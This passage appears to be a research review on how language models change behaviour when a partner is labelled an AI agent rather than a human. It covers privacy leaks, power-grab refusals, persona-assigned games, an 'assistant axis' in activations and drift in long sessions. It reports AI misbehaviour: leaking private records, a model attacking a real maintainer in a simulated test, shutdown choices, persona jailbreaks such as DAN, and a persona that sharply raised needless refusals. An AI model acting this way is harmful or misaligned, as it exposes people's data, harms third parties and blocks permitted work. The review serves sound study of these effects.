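The agent received 0.8 more fields than the ordinary human, and the human engineer received 0.6 more. Taken at face value, three-quarters of the gap between the ordinary human and the agent therefore appears even when the recipient is human. The remaining 0.2-field difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.259).

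These figures are too imprecise to show that GPT-4o treats engineers and agents alike. The researchers also didn't correct for making three comparisons. A standard correction multiplies each p-value by three, which gives 0.018 for the agent against the ordinary human and 0.09 for the engineer against the ordinary human. GPT-4o fairly clearly disclosed more to the agent than to the ordinary human, but it is much less clear which part of the agent's description was responsible.

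GPT-4o may have given both the engineer and the agent more because it assumed that anyone inside the organisation's data systems had permission to see the records. The wording may also have had an effect, because an incomplete record looks like an error in a data-processing workflow. The words "multi-agent pipeline" may also imply that the model itself is a component whose job is to pass data along. None of these explanations requires a norm that treats humans and AIs differently.

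The experiment lacks a condition in which an AI agent asks for the data outside the technical setting, such as a personal assistant program that uses the secure portal for its owner. If the technical setting caused the higher disclosure, GPT-4o should disclose about 4.2 fields to this agent, as it did to the ordinary human. If the cause was that the recipient is an AI, the number should stay close to 5.0. The same problem affects any experiment that uses technical vocabulary only with the AI partner.

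### The unconfirmed result for Llama

Llama 3.3 had the largest gap in the main experiment, at 23 points in text, but the researchers found no significant effect when they tested it under the more controlled conditions (p = 0.558). They don't report average field counts for this test, so it is hard to tell whether the gap disappeared or the test was too imprecise to detect it.

The result matters because Llama contributed about half of the average increase in the main experiment. Without Llama, the leak rate in text rises by 7.6 points, from 88.5% to 96.1%, instead of by 11.5. El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that the effect is completely absent in Llama, which seems too strong because the model leaked so much more to agents in the main experiment. Its response to the label may depend on details of the prompt that changed between the two tests.

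The formal definition of the effect is also easy to meet, because it requires only that a model leak more to agents than to humans in at least one context, with everything else the same. Llama could meet it in text while leaking more to humans in JSON. A disposition to be less careful with AIs would have to appear in both formats.

### A pilot study of attention heads

El Yagoubi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside a model. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers suggest that post-training makes some heads suppress private data, and that these heads become less active when the recipient is an AI agent.

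In a pilot study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 229 of the model's 1,024 attention heads were more active when the recipient was human. When the researchers switched off the head with the largest difference, the model revealed a social security number to a human. When they copied activity from a run with a human recipient into a run with an AI agent as recipient, the model protected the data again.

The researchers present this as a direction for future work. The small Llama model was not one of the four in the main experiment, and they describe it as the least susceptible to the effect they wanted to explain. Switching off a head can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to privacy, so the result would be stronger evidence if switching off other heads did not cause leaks. Even a confirmed privacy head would be compatible with several explanations, because a model would need some internal component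 either to apply one character's norm about recipients or to switch characters.

### Requests for power from AI agents

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied requests that would change who holds power. In some, the user wants to gain power without taking it from anyone. In others, the user wants another party to lose power but gains none themselves. In a third group, the user wants to take power from another party, which the researchers call power grabbing. As a control, they included requests that shift no power but a cautious assistant might still refuse, such as finding out about a private person or writing bleak fiction.

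The researchers rewrote 504 power-shifting requests and 192 control requests to make the user an AI agent. They left out requests about health because health gains don't apply to an AI agent. In one power grab, a new PhD graduate wants to be appointed to a post that would take control of a research archive's licensing terms away from its contributors. The AI version begins "I'm a newly deployed AI research agent" and is otherwise the same.

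They sent each version once to 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Another language model judged whether each response gave any significant help towards the goal. Models refused AI agents more often in every category:

| Type of request | Refused, original version | Refused, AI agent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain power, nobody loses | 3.2% | 5.0% | 2.01 |
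| Another party loses power, user gains nothing | 13.6% | 19.9% | 2.24 |
| Take power from another party | 21.8% | 29.7% | 2.13 |
| Control, no power shifts | 20.3% | 23.3% | 1.43 |

The odds of refusal are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing, so an odds ratio of 2 means that the label doubles the odds. These ratios estimate the change for a given model and a given request, so they are larger than the overall percentages suggest. For power grabs, the overall rates give a ratio of only about 1.5. The overall change is smaller because it includes many requests so harmless, or so objectionable, that a model gives the same answer whoever asks.

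For power-shifting requests, 23 of the 24 models switched to refusing the agent more often than they switched to helping it, and American and Chinese models behaved alike. The tendency was weaker for the control requests, where 17 of the 24 models showed it.

The label made the most difference to power grabs against a single person, where refusals nearly doubled, from 11.9% to 22.3%. For power grabs against a whole society, they rose from 38.7% to 45.2%. Requests for someone else to lose power, with no gain for the user, didn't show the same pattern. Refusals of those rose from 10.7% to 15.3% when the target was an individual and from 22.5% to 32.4% when it was a society. The larger effect for power grabs against individuals therefore may not mean that models are especially protective of individuals when an AI threatens their position.

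### What else changed in the AI version

The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but making the requester an AI sometimes required other adjustments. They replaced personal details such as family ties, and they turned a junior employee into a newly deployed agent and a dominant figure into an agent that already runs the core systems. In 19 requests, they also reworded the final question.

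Some goals, such as getting a promotion or holding public office, also make less sense for an AI. If a model replied only that an AI can't hold the position, the response would count as a refusal, even though it would be based on doubt about the premise and not on a need to protect anyone.

The original requests never state that the user is human. The researchers assumed that models would read them as coming from people, which seems reasonable, but the experiment still compares a user who gives an unusual fact about their identity with one who gives none. In another part of the study, the researchers added the nationalities of the user and of the other party, and refusals rose by at least as much as they did for AI agents:

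| Type of request | Rise with an AI agent (points) | Rise with named nationalities (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain power, nobody loses | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Another party loses power, user gains nothing | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Take power from another party | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Control, no power shifts | 3.1 | 4.4 |

So models might become more cautious whenever a prompt draws attention to who is involved. Nationalities are an imperfect comparison because they can make a request sound like an international dispute, and because these figures include the health requests that the AI version left out. Adding "I am a human" to the original requests would be a fairer test. If refusals rose as much as they did with "I am an AI agent", the gap would have little to do with AIs.

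Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, by analogy with tests of implicit bias in people, but many current models normally reason before they answer. In a preliminary test of eight models, reasoning lowered refusals overall. Its effect on the gap between AI agents and other users is unknown.

### The protective-assistant hypothesis

The simplest character-switch explanation is that a model plays a less careful character when told its partner is an AI than when told its partner is human. A careful character should both protect private records and refuse to help with power grabs, so if this explanation is right, both kinds of caution should decline together under an AI label.

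Suppose that the careful assistant protects all the data in 30% of the privacy scenarios and refuses 35% of power grabs, while the careless character never protects all the data and refuses 5% of power grabs. To match the text results in the privacy study, the careful assistant needs a weight of 0.56 with humans and 0.17 with AI agents. With those weights, refusals of power grabs should fall from 22% with humans to 10% with AI agents, but they rose from 22% to 30%.

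Different numbers would change the size of the predicted fall but not its direction, as long as the careful character is more careful in both tasks. The opposite idea, that AI labels bring out a more careful character, fails in the same way because it predicts fewer leaks to agents.

However, no model appeared in both studies. The models in the privacy study date from 2024, and most of those in the power study are much newer. Perhaps older models did become less careful with AIs, and developers have since trained newer ones to be wary of them. Together, the results are good evidence against a general rule about language models, but they can't rule out a general change of character in any particular model.

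There is also little reason to think that a model will be protective just because it knows a human is involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) simulated a security test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software maintainer. Adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test did not lower the attack rate. The contrast was between real and simulated people, not between humans and AIs, but the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person.

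### Explanations that fit both studies

A single character could produce both results if it had norms about who may receive what. It might hold that an organisation's own systems may receive the data they need for a task, but that AI agents should not acquire power. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest something similar about privacy, based on the theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether sharing information is acceptable depends on the setting and the recipient. For example, a doctor may send a diagnosis to a laboratory but not to the patient's employer.

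Some details don't fit this account easily. In the privacy study, the human engineer received almost as much data as the AI agent, so the norm would have to concern the recipient's role more than whether it is human. In the power study, refusals increased just as much when the AI agent gained nothing as when it took power for itself. A norm against AIs gaining power can't explain that, though a broader norm against AIs interfering in who holds power could. Neither norm explains the smaller increase in refusals of the control requests.

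Differences in what the model believes about the agent fit the two studies about equally well. In the privacy study, the system prompt, which normally comes from whoever runs the service, places the agent inside the organisation's systems, so a model could reasonably infer that the agent has permission to see the records. In the power study, the user says it is an AI agent and asks for something that few operators would want an agent to pursue. The model might infer that the agent is malfunctioning or that someone is misusing it. The same character, with the same standard of caution, would then share more in the privacy study and help less in the power study.

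The model may also be responding to the wording of the prompts. A prompt about a pipeline resembles routine data transfer, while one in which an AI agent asks how to take power from people resembles an AI safety test or the start of a story about a dangerous machine. The model could give the expected response to each without any general tendency in how it treats AIs.

The model may also be switching characters in a more complicated way. El Yagoubi and colleagues compare their result to a well-known trick in which a user tells a model to play "DAN", a character without safety rules. Similarly, the pipeline prompt could lead the model to play an obedient software component, and the request for power could lead it to play an assistant that is suspicious of other AIs. But here we choose each character after seeing the result, so this explanation fits both studies but doesn't predict what a third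 would find.

Martorell and colleagues note that earlier evidence on AI partners was also mixed. In the 2024 trust games by Xie and colleagues, most models trusted a partner less when the prompt described it as a language-model agent. A model that is reluctant to send money to an AI but willing to send it medical records probably doesn't have one general attitude to AIs, though the models and prompts again differed between the studies.

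### Tests on the same models

Researchers could narrow the options by giving both tasks to the same models and changing one feature at a time.

The prompt could state that the operator has verified the recipient's permission to see the records, whether the recipient is a human or an agent. If models leak more to agents because they assume that agents have permission, the gap between agents and humans should close. When an existing power request would give power to the user, an AI agent making that request would hold the power itself, so those results alone can't show whether models object to AIs holding power or to AIs asking about it. To test this, an AI agent could ask on behalf of a named person who would hold the power.

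The test with an unrelated choice would work here too. After the model deals with an AI agent, researchers could, for instance, ask it how much of their savings a friend should put into a risky investment. The control requests in the power study come close to this, but the AI agent still receives the help, so a model that distrusts AIs has a reason to refuse. A character switch would become much more plausible if the model gave bolder advice about the savings after dealing with a pipeline agent and more cautious advice after an AI asked it for power.

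## Games in which the model is given a character openly

Researchers can't easily test for a character switch if they choose the characters only after seeing the results. Some experiments avoid this by assigning a character in the prompt, such as an altruist or a ruthless trader, and comparing the model's choices in that role with its default play. These experiments measure how a model plays a known character, but they don't show that a partner label would ever make it adopt that character.

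### Altruists and traders in GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, assigned characters to three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They wrote three descriptions each for altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive characters, including a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader". A control group had a neutral description, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or none. They randomly varied the formatting and wording of the 15 prompts to create 450 simulated participants.

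Each participant played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a program that always cooperated, always defected, or copied the participant's previous move (a strategy called tit for tat). Each also played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to a partner who has no say. These are the average results:

| Assigned character | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
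|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| None or neutral | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The characters ranked in the same order in both games, so the descriptions did more than trigger one memorised move. But cooperation varied widely within each group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard deviation was at least 37 points in every group, more than the 33-point gap between the average altruist and the average competitor.

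If default play were a mixture of the altruist and the competitor, these figures would put the altruist's weight at roughly 0.67 in the prisoner's dilemma but only 0.37 in the dictator game. The model may play the altruist with a different probability in each game, or the default may be a separate character that cooperates when its partner might cooperate back but is less generous otherwise.

The model did not always play its character as Phelps and Russell predicted. They expected altruists to cooperate whatever the partner did, but in the two older versions of the model, altruists cooperated much less with partners who defected. In the newest version, altruists cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner. The cooperative characters were more forgiving than expected, treating a partner who always defected much like one who defected first and then copied their moves. In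 the dictator game, altruists did not give a significantly larger share than cooperative characters did. This may be because the instructions told every participant, including the philanthropist, that the object was to earn money for themselves.

The selfish characters cooperated more than predicted, but they may still have been playing the part. Each player received $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received $7 and the other player received nothing. Against a tit-for-tat partner who starts by cooperating, a player who always cooperates earns $30 over six rounds, while one who always defects earns $7 + 5 × $3 = $22. A shrewd selfish player should therefore cooperate with this partner for most of the game. The dictator game is a better test of selfishness because the partner can't reward or punish the player. In that game, the selfish characters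 gave away only 5%.

### Characters in newer models

Newer models can carry out an aggressive instruction much more thoroughly. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, four models produced strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. These are the cooperation rates when strategies with given attitudes met:

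| Model | Two aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Two cooperative | Two neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 0% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 3% | 100% | 88% |

Asking for cooperation barely changed the results for three of the four models, because their neutral strategies already cooperated almost every time. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in teamwork, where descriptions such as "cold" and "harsh" had large effects but "kind" and "warm" added little. The paper attributes this to post-training, which had already made the models agreeable. An experiment on partner labels therefore needs a game in which the default level of cooperation can both rise and fall.

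Longer, less direct descriptions seem to have weaker effects. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies of 20 Portuguese characters, including a mechanic who distrusts smooth talkers and a retired fisherman who shares his catch. Four small open models played each character at two temperatures, which gave 160 sessions of 15 rounds. In each round, the model talked with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini before both chose to split or steal, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to decide "based on who you are, not what seems fair".

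Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Characters the researchers classed as self-interested stole more often than trusting characters but still mostly cooperated. Play also depended heavily on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, while the two Gemma models varied their play much more.

The experiment had no condition without a biography, so we can't tell how far any character changed a model's default behavior. The partner also had no fixed strategy, and its friendliness may have encouraged cooperation. Still, models with self-interested biographies, such as that of a student who coldly does whatever benefits him most, cooperated far more than most of the aggressive strategies. Different models and games may explain part of this difference, but an aggressive attitude is also close to an instruction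 about which move to make. A partner label gives a model less guidance on how to play than either a biography or an attitude.

### Whether a character's effects carry over

The consistent order in Phelps and Russell's two games suggests that an assigned character can carry over from one task to another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this more systematically in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), though with questions instead of games. They described a person to the model, changed one of 57 attributes, such as willingness to take risks, and measured how much the change affected the model's odds of choosing answer A over answer B. They tested small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after post-training.

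The effect of post-training on the models' responsiveness varied by attribute and task. In OLMo-3, the first stage strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues used 181 questions to estimate a separate multiplier for each combination. On 45 new questions, these multipliers predicted the effects better than a single overall multiplier in six of the seven model families, although the evidence was strong only for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

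The multipliers were much less useful for other model families or reworded prompts. When the researchers applied one family's multipliers to another, after adjusting their overall strength, the multipliers did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. When the prompt was reworded, estimating the multipliers again worked better than reusing the old ones in all six families tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old multipliers often remained useful.

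Other details of the character can also greatly weaken a trait's effect. When the researchers put a single trait into a full profile of a person, models without post-training showed only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. The figure might differ for larger models, post-trained models, or games. The result is still a reason not to assume that a character measured with a one-line prompt will behave the same way inside a company's long system prompt.

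### Assigned characters with labelled partners

In a few experiments, researchers have given the model a character and also told it whether its partner was a human or an AI. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports trust games in which every model played invented people. Most models still trusted humans more than language-model agents. Vicuna-33b, an early open model, sent humans $0.40 more than usual and agents $0.84 less.

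An assigned character therefore doesn't always remove the effect of the label. But the assigned characters were all human, so they may have had human attitudes to machines that the default assistant lacks. The experiment also didn't test the same labels without an assigned character, so it can't show whether the characters made the gap larger or smaller. And since a partner in the trust game can return money, the characters may have expected less back from an agent. Repeating the comparison in a dictator game would remove that reason.

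Ballestero and colleagues combined the label "another person" with 50 profiles based on their human participants. The profiles made the models' answers more like people's and the models worse at matching each other, but the main results still held. They did not combine the profiles with the label "another LLM", so this experiment can't show how the profiles affect the gap in results between the labels.

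The most detailed recent experiment, in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026), gives the model a role instead of a personality. The model plays one of many AI instances that earn credits by completing tasks. Each instance pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between options that affect both its own credits and another instance's, and the description of that other instance varies between prompts.

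GPT-5.6 Sol often agreed to shut down so that its partner would receive 10,000 extra credits when the prompt called the partner its "continuation". It almost never agreed when the prompt called the partner a "fork", even though both prompts described the partner as having an exact copy of the model's context so far. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as greater concern for a partner that seems closer to the model itself. But "continuation" may also suggest that the model would survive its own shutdown, in which case the label changed what the model would seem to lose by shutting down.

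Claude Fable 5.1 gave almost every partner's credits as much weight as its own. But when the prompt said that this was a repeated evaluation and that success meant a high average number of credits, Fable gave more weight to credits for its own continuation or fork than to credits for other instances. The same instruction made GPT-5.6 Sol much less cooperative with nearly every partner, including its own continuation. Stating a model's goal in the prompt can therefore create differences in how one model treats partners with different labels and reduce them in another.

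All the partners were AIs, so these results don't show how an assigned role changes the effect of labeling a partner human or AI. Perrault and Wilder also warn that changing the suggested role can dramatically change how current models behave. Some of the play may reflect what the exercise seemed to call for. GLM 5.3, the third model, mentioned a test, simulation or other artificial scenario in 19% of its sampled responses in the basic version.

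### A crossed experiment

None of these studies varies the assigned character and the partner label independently. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) uses this kind of design to study a different question. Its players are an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. The prompt either describes their identity and motives or doesn't, and either shows the payoffs or hides them. Players who care about payoffs should move to an equilibrium once they can see them, whatever their identity, while players who follow their identity should stay in character even when that lowers their payoff.

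Applied to partner labels, with invented cooperation rates, the design might give these results:

| Character in the prompt | Human partner | AI partner | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 34% | 40 |
| Assistant | 90% | 88% | 2 |

Telling the model to play the assistant cut the gap from about 40 points to 2, which suggests that the partner's label normally changes the character and that the instruction prevented this. If the model always played the assistant by default, and the assistant expected less of AIs or thought it owed them less, the instruction should have left the gap near 40 points. The remaining 2 points could mean that the assistant treats AIs slightly worse, or that in about one of every 40 runs with an AI the model instead plays a strategist who cooperates 10% of the time.

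With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the gap fell by 38 points, give or take 15, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. The remaining gap is 2 points, give or take 9, so it is much less certain that any gap remains. Measuring it to within 2 points would take about 1,900 runs per condition.

Rates near 100% also leave less room for a gap. Comparing odds instead of percentages is one way to allow for this. Without an assigned character, the odds of cooperating are about 5.5 times as high with a human as with an AI. If the label had the same effect on the odds and the assistant cooperated with 90% of humans, the assistant would cooperate with 62% of AIs. The lack of room could therefore shrink the gap from 40 points to 28, but not to 2.

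The result would still not settle the question, because an explicit instruction may outweigh the label. A single character with a norm about AIs might keep that norm but not act on it when the prompt tells it to be helpful and cooperative. The risk is greatest when the character's description nearly states which move to make. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which crosses agreeable and disagreeable characters with different descriptions of classic psychology experiments, acknowledges that the wording of its character descriptions overlaps with several of the outcomes it measures.

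The assigned assistant may also differ from the character that the model plays without instructions. In the example, the instruction raised cooperation with humans from 74% to 90%, so it changed the model's behavior even when the partner was labelled human. The instruction may have removed the runs in which the model played a strategist, as the character-switch account would suggest, or it may have replaced an ordinary assistant who is wary of AIs with a kinder one who isn't. In the second case, the gap between human and AI partners would depend on the character, even though the label had never changed the character.

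The instruction may also have changed what the model took itself to be. "You are a helpful AI assistant" identifies the player as an AI under both labels, so every other prompt in the experiment should also identify the player as an AI.

Two more assigned characters would help with the other objections. One is a strategist, and the other is a botanist whose description is as long as the assistant's but says nothing about kindness or calculation. If the label normally changes the character, we might expect results like these:

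| Character in the prompt | Human partner | AI partner | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 12% | 10% | 2 |
| Botanist | 73% | 35% | 38 |

The botanist tests whether assigning any character, even an irrelevant one, makes the model ignore the label. If the gap also disappeared for the botanist, researchers could conclude little about a switch in character from the small gap for the assistant. They could also have the assigned assistant play the game of guessing two thirds of the average. If it still guesses lower against AIs than against humans, the label is still affecting its expectations despite the instruction.

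Even this larger experiment can't rule out that the default is a third character with its own norm about AIs. To test that, researchers would need to use the characters they had measured to predict the model's other choices, such as whether it takes an unrelated gamble. If the model plays those characters poorly, the predictions would be unreliable.

### Choosing a character and playing it well

When a model that should be playing an altruist defects, it may be playing a different character (a failure of what Zhang and colleagues call persona selection) or playing the altruist badly (a failure of persona realization).

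GPT-3.5 cooperated in 67% of rounds when given the character of an altruist, compared with 56% in the control group. Two different patterns of play could produce that 67% average. The model might have played a perfect altruist, who always cooperates, in a quarter of games and its default character in the rest, since 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 56% = 67%. Or it might have played a half-hearted altruist in every game, cooperating 67% of the time.

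Zhang and colleagues added a description of an "accountable professional" to every prompt they gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This professional asks for missing information, admits when a task is impossible, challenges false premises and doesn't give in to pressure. The description improved the model's results on six of 12 tests and worsened them on the other six. When a user's request was still unclear, the model asked for clarification 82% of the time, up from 71%. But when the user had already supplied enough information, it went ahead only 54% of the time, down from 73%. On a test of needless refusals, its rejection rate rose from 21% to 70%.

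The description seems to have made the model more likely to object or ask questions even where a good professional would just do the work. Zhang and colleagues would call this a selection problem, because their definition of selection includes choosing the version of the character that suits the task. A model that rightly asked for clarification but asked about the wrong detail would have a realization problem. Zhang and colleagues can't observe selection directly, so they infer it from the kind of action the model takes, such as asking or answering. A cooperation rate is even less informative, because it is a single number that reflects both the character and how well the model plays it.

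A model can also play its character faithfully and still seem not to. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies were generally less cooperative than collective ones, but Claude's selfish strategies became more cooperative than its collective ones late in a game about a shared resource, probably because the players using them had used up so much of the resource earlier that they needed it to recover. Models also differ in how they interpret the same character. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), when early chatbots played selfish receivers in a repeated trust game, Claude returned none of the money, Google's Bard returned 9% and GPT-4 returned 19%.

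If the model plays an assigned character poorly, it could mislead an experimenter who uses assigned characters to test for a character switch. In the crossed experiment, suppose that the strategist cooperates with 10% of AIs when it appears without instructions, but with 30% when the model is assigned the role and plays it poorly. From the default rate of 34% with AIs, the experimenter would infer a weight of 0.07 on the assistant, when the true weight is 0.31. If the assistant takes the safe option in an unrelated gamble 70% of the time and the strategist 30%, the experimenter would predict the safe option in 33% of runs with an AI partner. The model would actually take it in 42%, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that no character switch had happened.

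## Measurements of character inside models and in long conversations

When a model that should be playing a strategist cooperates, the choice alone doesn't show whether it stopped playing the strategist or played it badly. The model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for telling which happened. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can instead examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. If labeling the partner human or AI changes the character, the activations should change much as they do when a prompt openly assigns a different character.

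### The direction that separates the assistant from other characters

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in this space, so the point lies further along a trait's direction when the text shows more of that trait.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) that separates the default assistant from other characters. They used 275 roles, including consultants, pirates and ghosts. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. One question was what it thought of people who take credit for others' work. Another model then picked out the answers that expressed the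 role.

For each role, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of these answers. They did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself, with no system prompt or with an instruction such as "Respond as yourself". The assistant direction is the difference between two averages:

*v* = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the fully played roles)

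The position of a new text is then *h* · *v* / |*v*|, where *h* is the model's activations on that text. A higher number means the model is closer to its default assistant.

In all three models, Lu and colleagues found a direction similar to *v* by a second method, so *v* wasn't just a product of the subtraction. They looked for the direction along which the roles differed most from each other, without specifying which one was the assistant. This direction ran from bards, ghosts and other colourful characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay 3% of the way along the range from one end.

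The direction has an important weakness for studying partner labels, because it measures how much a character resembles the assistant, not how kind it is. In Gemma, the roles at the assistant end include analyst and forecaster. In Llama, the traits closest to the default assistant include both "strategic" and "generous". A model could therefore change from a considerate assistant to a calculating game player and barely move along this direction.

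### Changing the activations directly

Lu and colleagues tested whether the direction affects what a model writes by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations at every token. They began with 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. With unchanged activations, the models usually took on the job but still described themselves as AIs. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant in the economist role, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. In the debugger role, it wrote that it was a developer called Alex Carter. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

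The researchers also used prompts that tell a model to play someone who would comply with harmful requests. These prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a character. Pushing the models towards the assistant character made harmful answers much less common. The models usually still answered, but with harmless advice.

A gentler method, activation capping, raises the model's position to a set minimum whenever it falls below that level, and otherwise leaves the activations unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of other abilities. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same tests, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

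A model's position along this direction also predicts its later behavior in the conversation. The researchers had models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then asked a harmful one. Position in the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers, which means it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so position can show that a model has moved away from the assistant character but not which character it is playing instead.

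Part of the direction seems to exist before post-training, as the persona selection account would predict. Lu and colleagues took two models that had only been pre-trained and pushed them towards the assistant. The models then more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often described a religious purpose.

### Topics that move a model away from the assistant

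To see whether ordinary conversations change a model's position, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play human users. For each combination of models, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. The three open models being tested all stayed near the assistant character when helping with code or writing. They drifted far from it in the other two areas, whichever model played the user.

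The content of the latest user message predicted much of the model's position in its next answer (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change from its previous answer (R² of 0.10). Checklists, technical questions and requests for edits kept models near the assistant character. Emotional disclosures moved them away from it, as did demands that they describe their own experience or stop "performing" their caution.

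These conversations varied in topic, but the user was always an AI playing a human, and no system prompt told the models this. The results therefore don't show that a model leaves the assistant character when it learns that its partner is an AI.

They do suggest one way an AI label could have this effect. A label such as "AI models like you" brings up the subject of AI and may lead the model to think about what it is. But the philosophical users pressed the model about its awareness for many turns, while a label is a few words in a list of rules. Being asked to choose from a payoff table also looks more like the technical tasks that kept models near the assistant than like those conversations.

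An experimenter could separate the effect of the topic from that of the partner by mentioning AI in both prompts. For example, the two players could divide the profits of an AI company, whether the partner is a human or an AI. If this brought the two positions together, the label had probably affected them by introducing AI as a topic.

### Long coding sessions without a change of partner

A long conversation can also change how a model presents itself, even when the partner stays the same. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied 57 real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied a session up to a given point. In the copy, they told the model to set the task aside and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They discarded the copy afterwards so the question couldn't affect the rest of the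 session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched an assistant's usual manner. After one real session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a later extension with newer models, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower and GPT-6 showed almost no drift.

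Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the cause was probably real agent work in the prompt rather than a long history with a particular user.

This result seems to contradict the finding that coding keeps models near the assistant, possibly because the two studies' measures track different things. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was answering coding questions. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question and scored the wording of the answer. They also pushed a model along one internal direction, but this did not reproduce the change in scores.

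Changes in the scores are also hard to interpret as changes of character. A model that says "I don't have preferences" in a new chat and "Python" after hours of debugging may be the same assistant speaking less formally. The measured change also depends on the judge. The main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5 over all 57 sessions, but five judges disagreed even about whether scores fell or rose.

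A reminder of about 78 tokens restored high scores in nearly every model. But the reminder told the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which nearly gives it the answers to questions about its preferences.

Experiments on partner labels should compare prompts with the same conversation history. A model that has exchanged code with an AI agent for an hour may differ from one in a new chat with a human for reasons unrelated to the partner.

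### Conversations between models

Some of the largest changes in manner have appeared when two models talk without a human. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite Anthropic's report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other, and these increases add up over many turns.

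Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model supporting a position and the other opposing it. They compared debates between copies of the same model with debates between different models, using 17 pairings of seven models. A separate program converted each response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style, so the study measured the text and not the models' activations.

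When two copies of the same model debated each other, the debates started out similar across models. Each model's debates then moved towards a different end region, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented unusually often on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 was the most adversarial, and Nemotron 3 Nano was forceful but highly agreeable. The models still diverged when both copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

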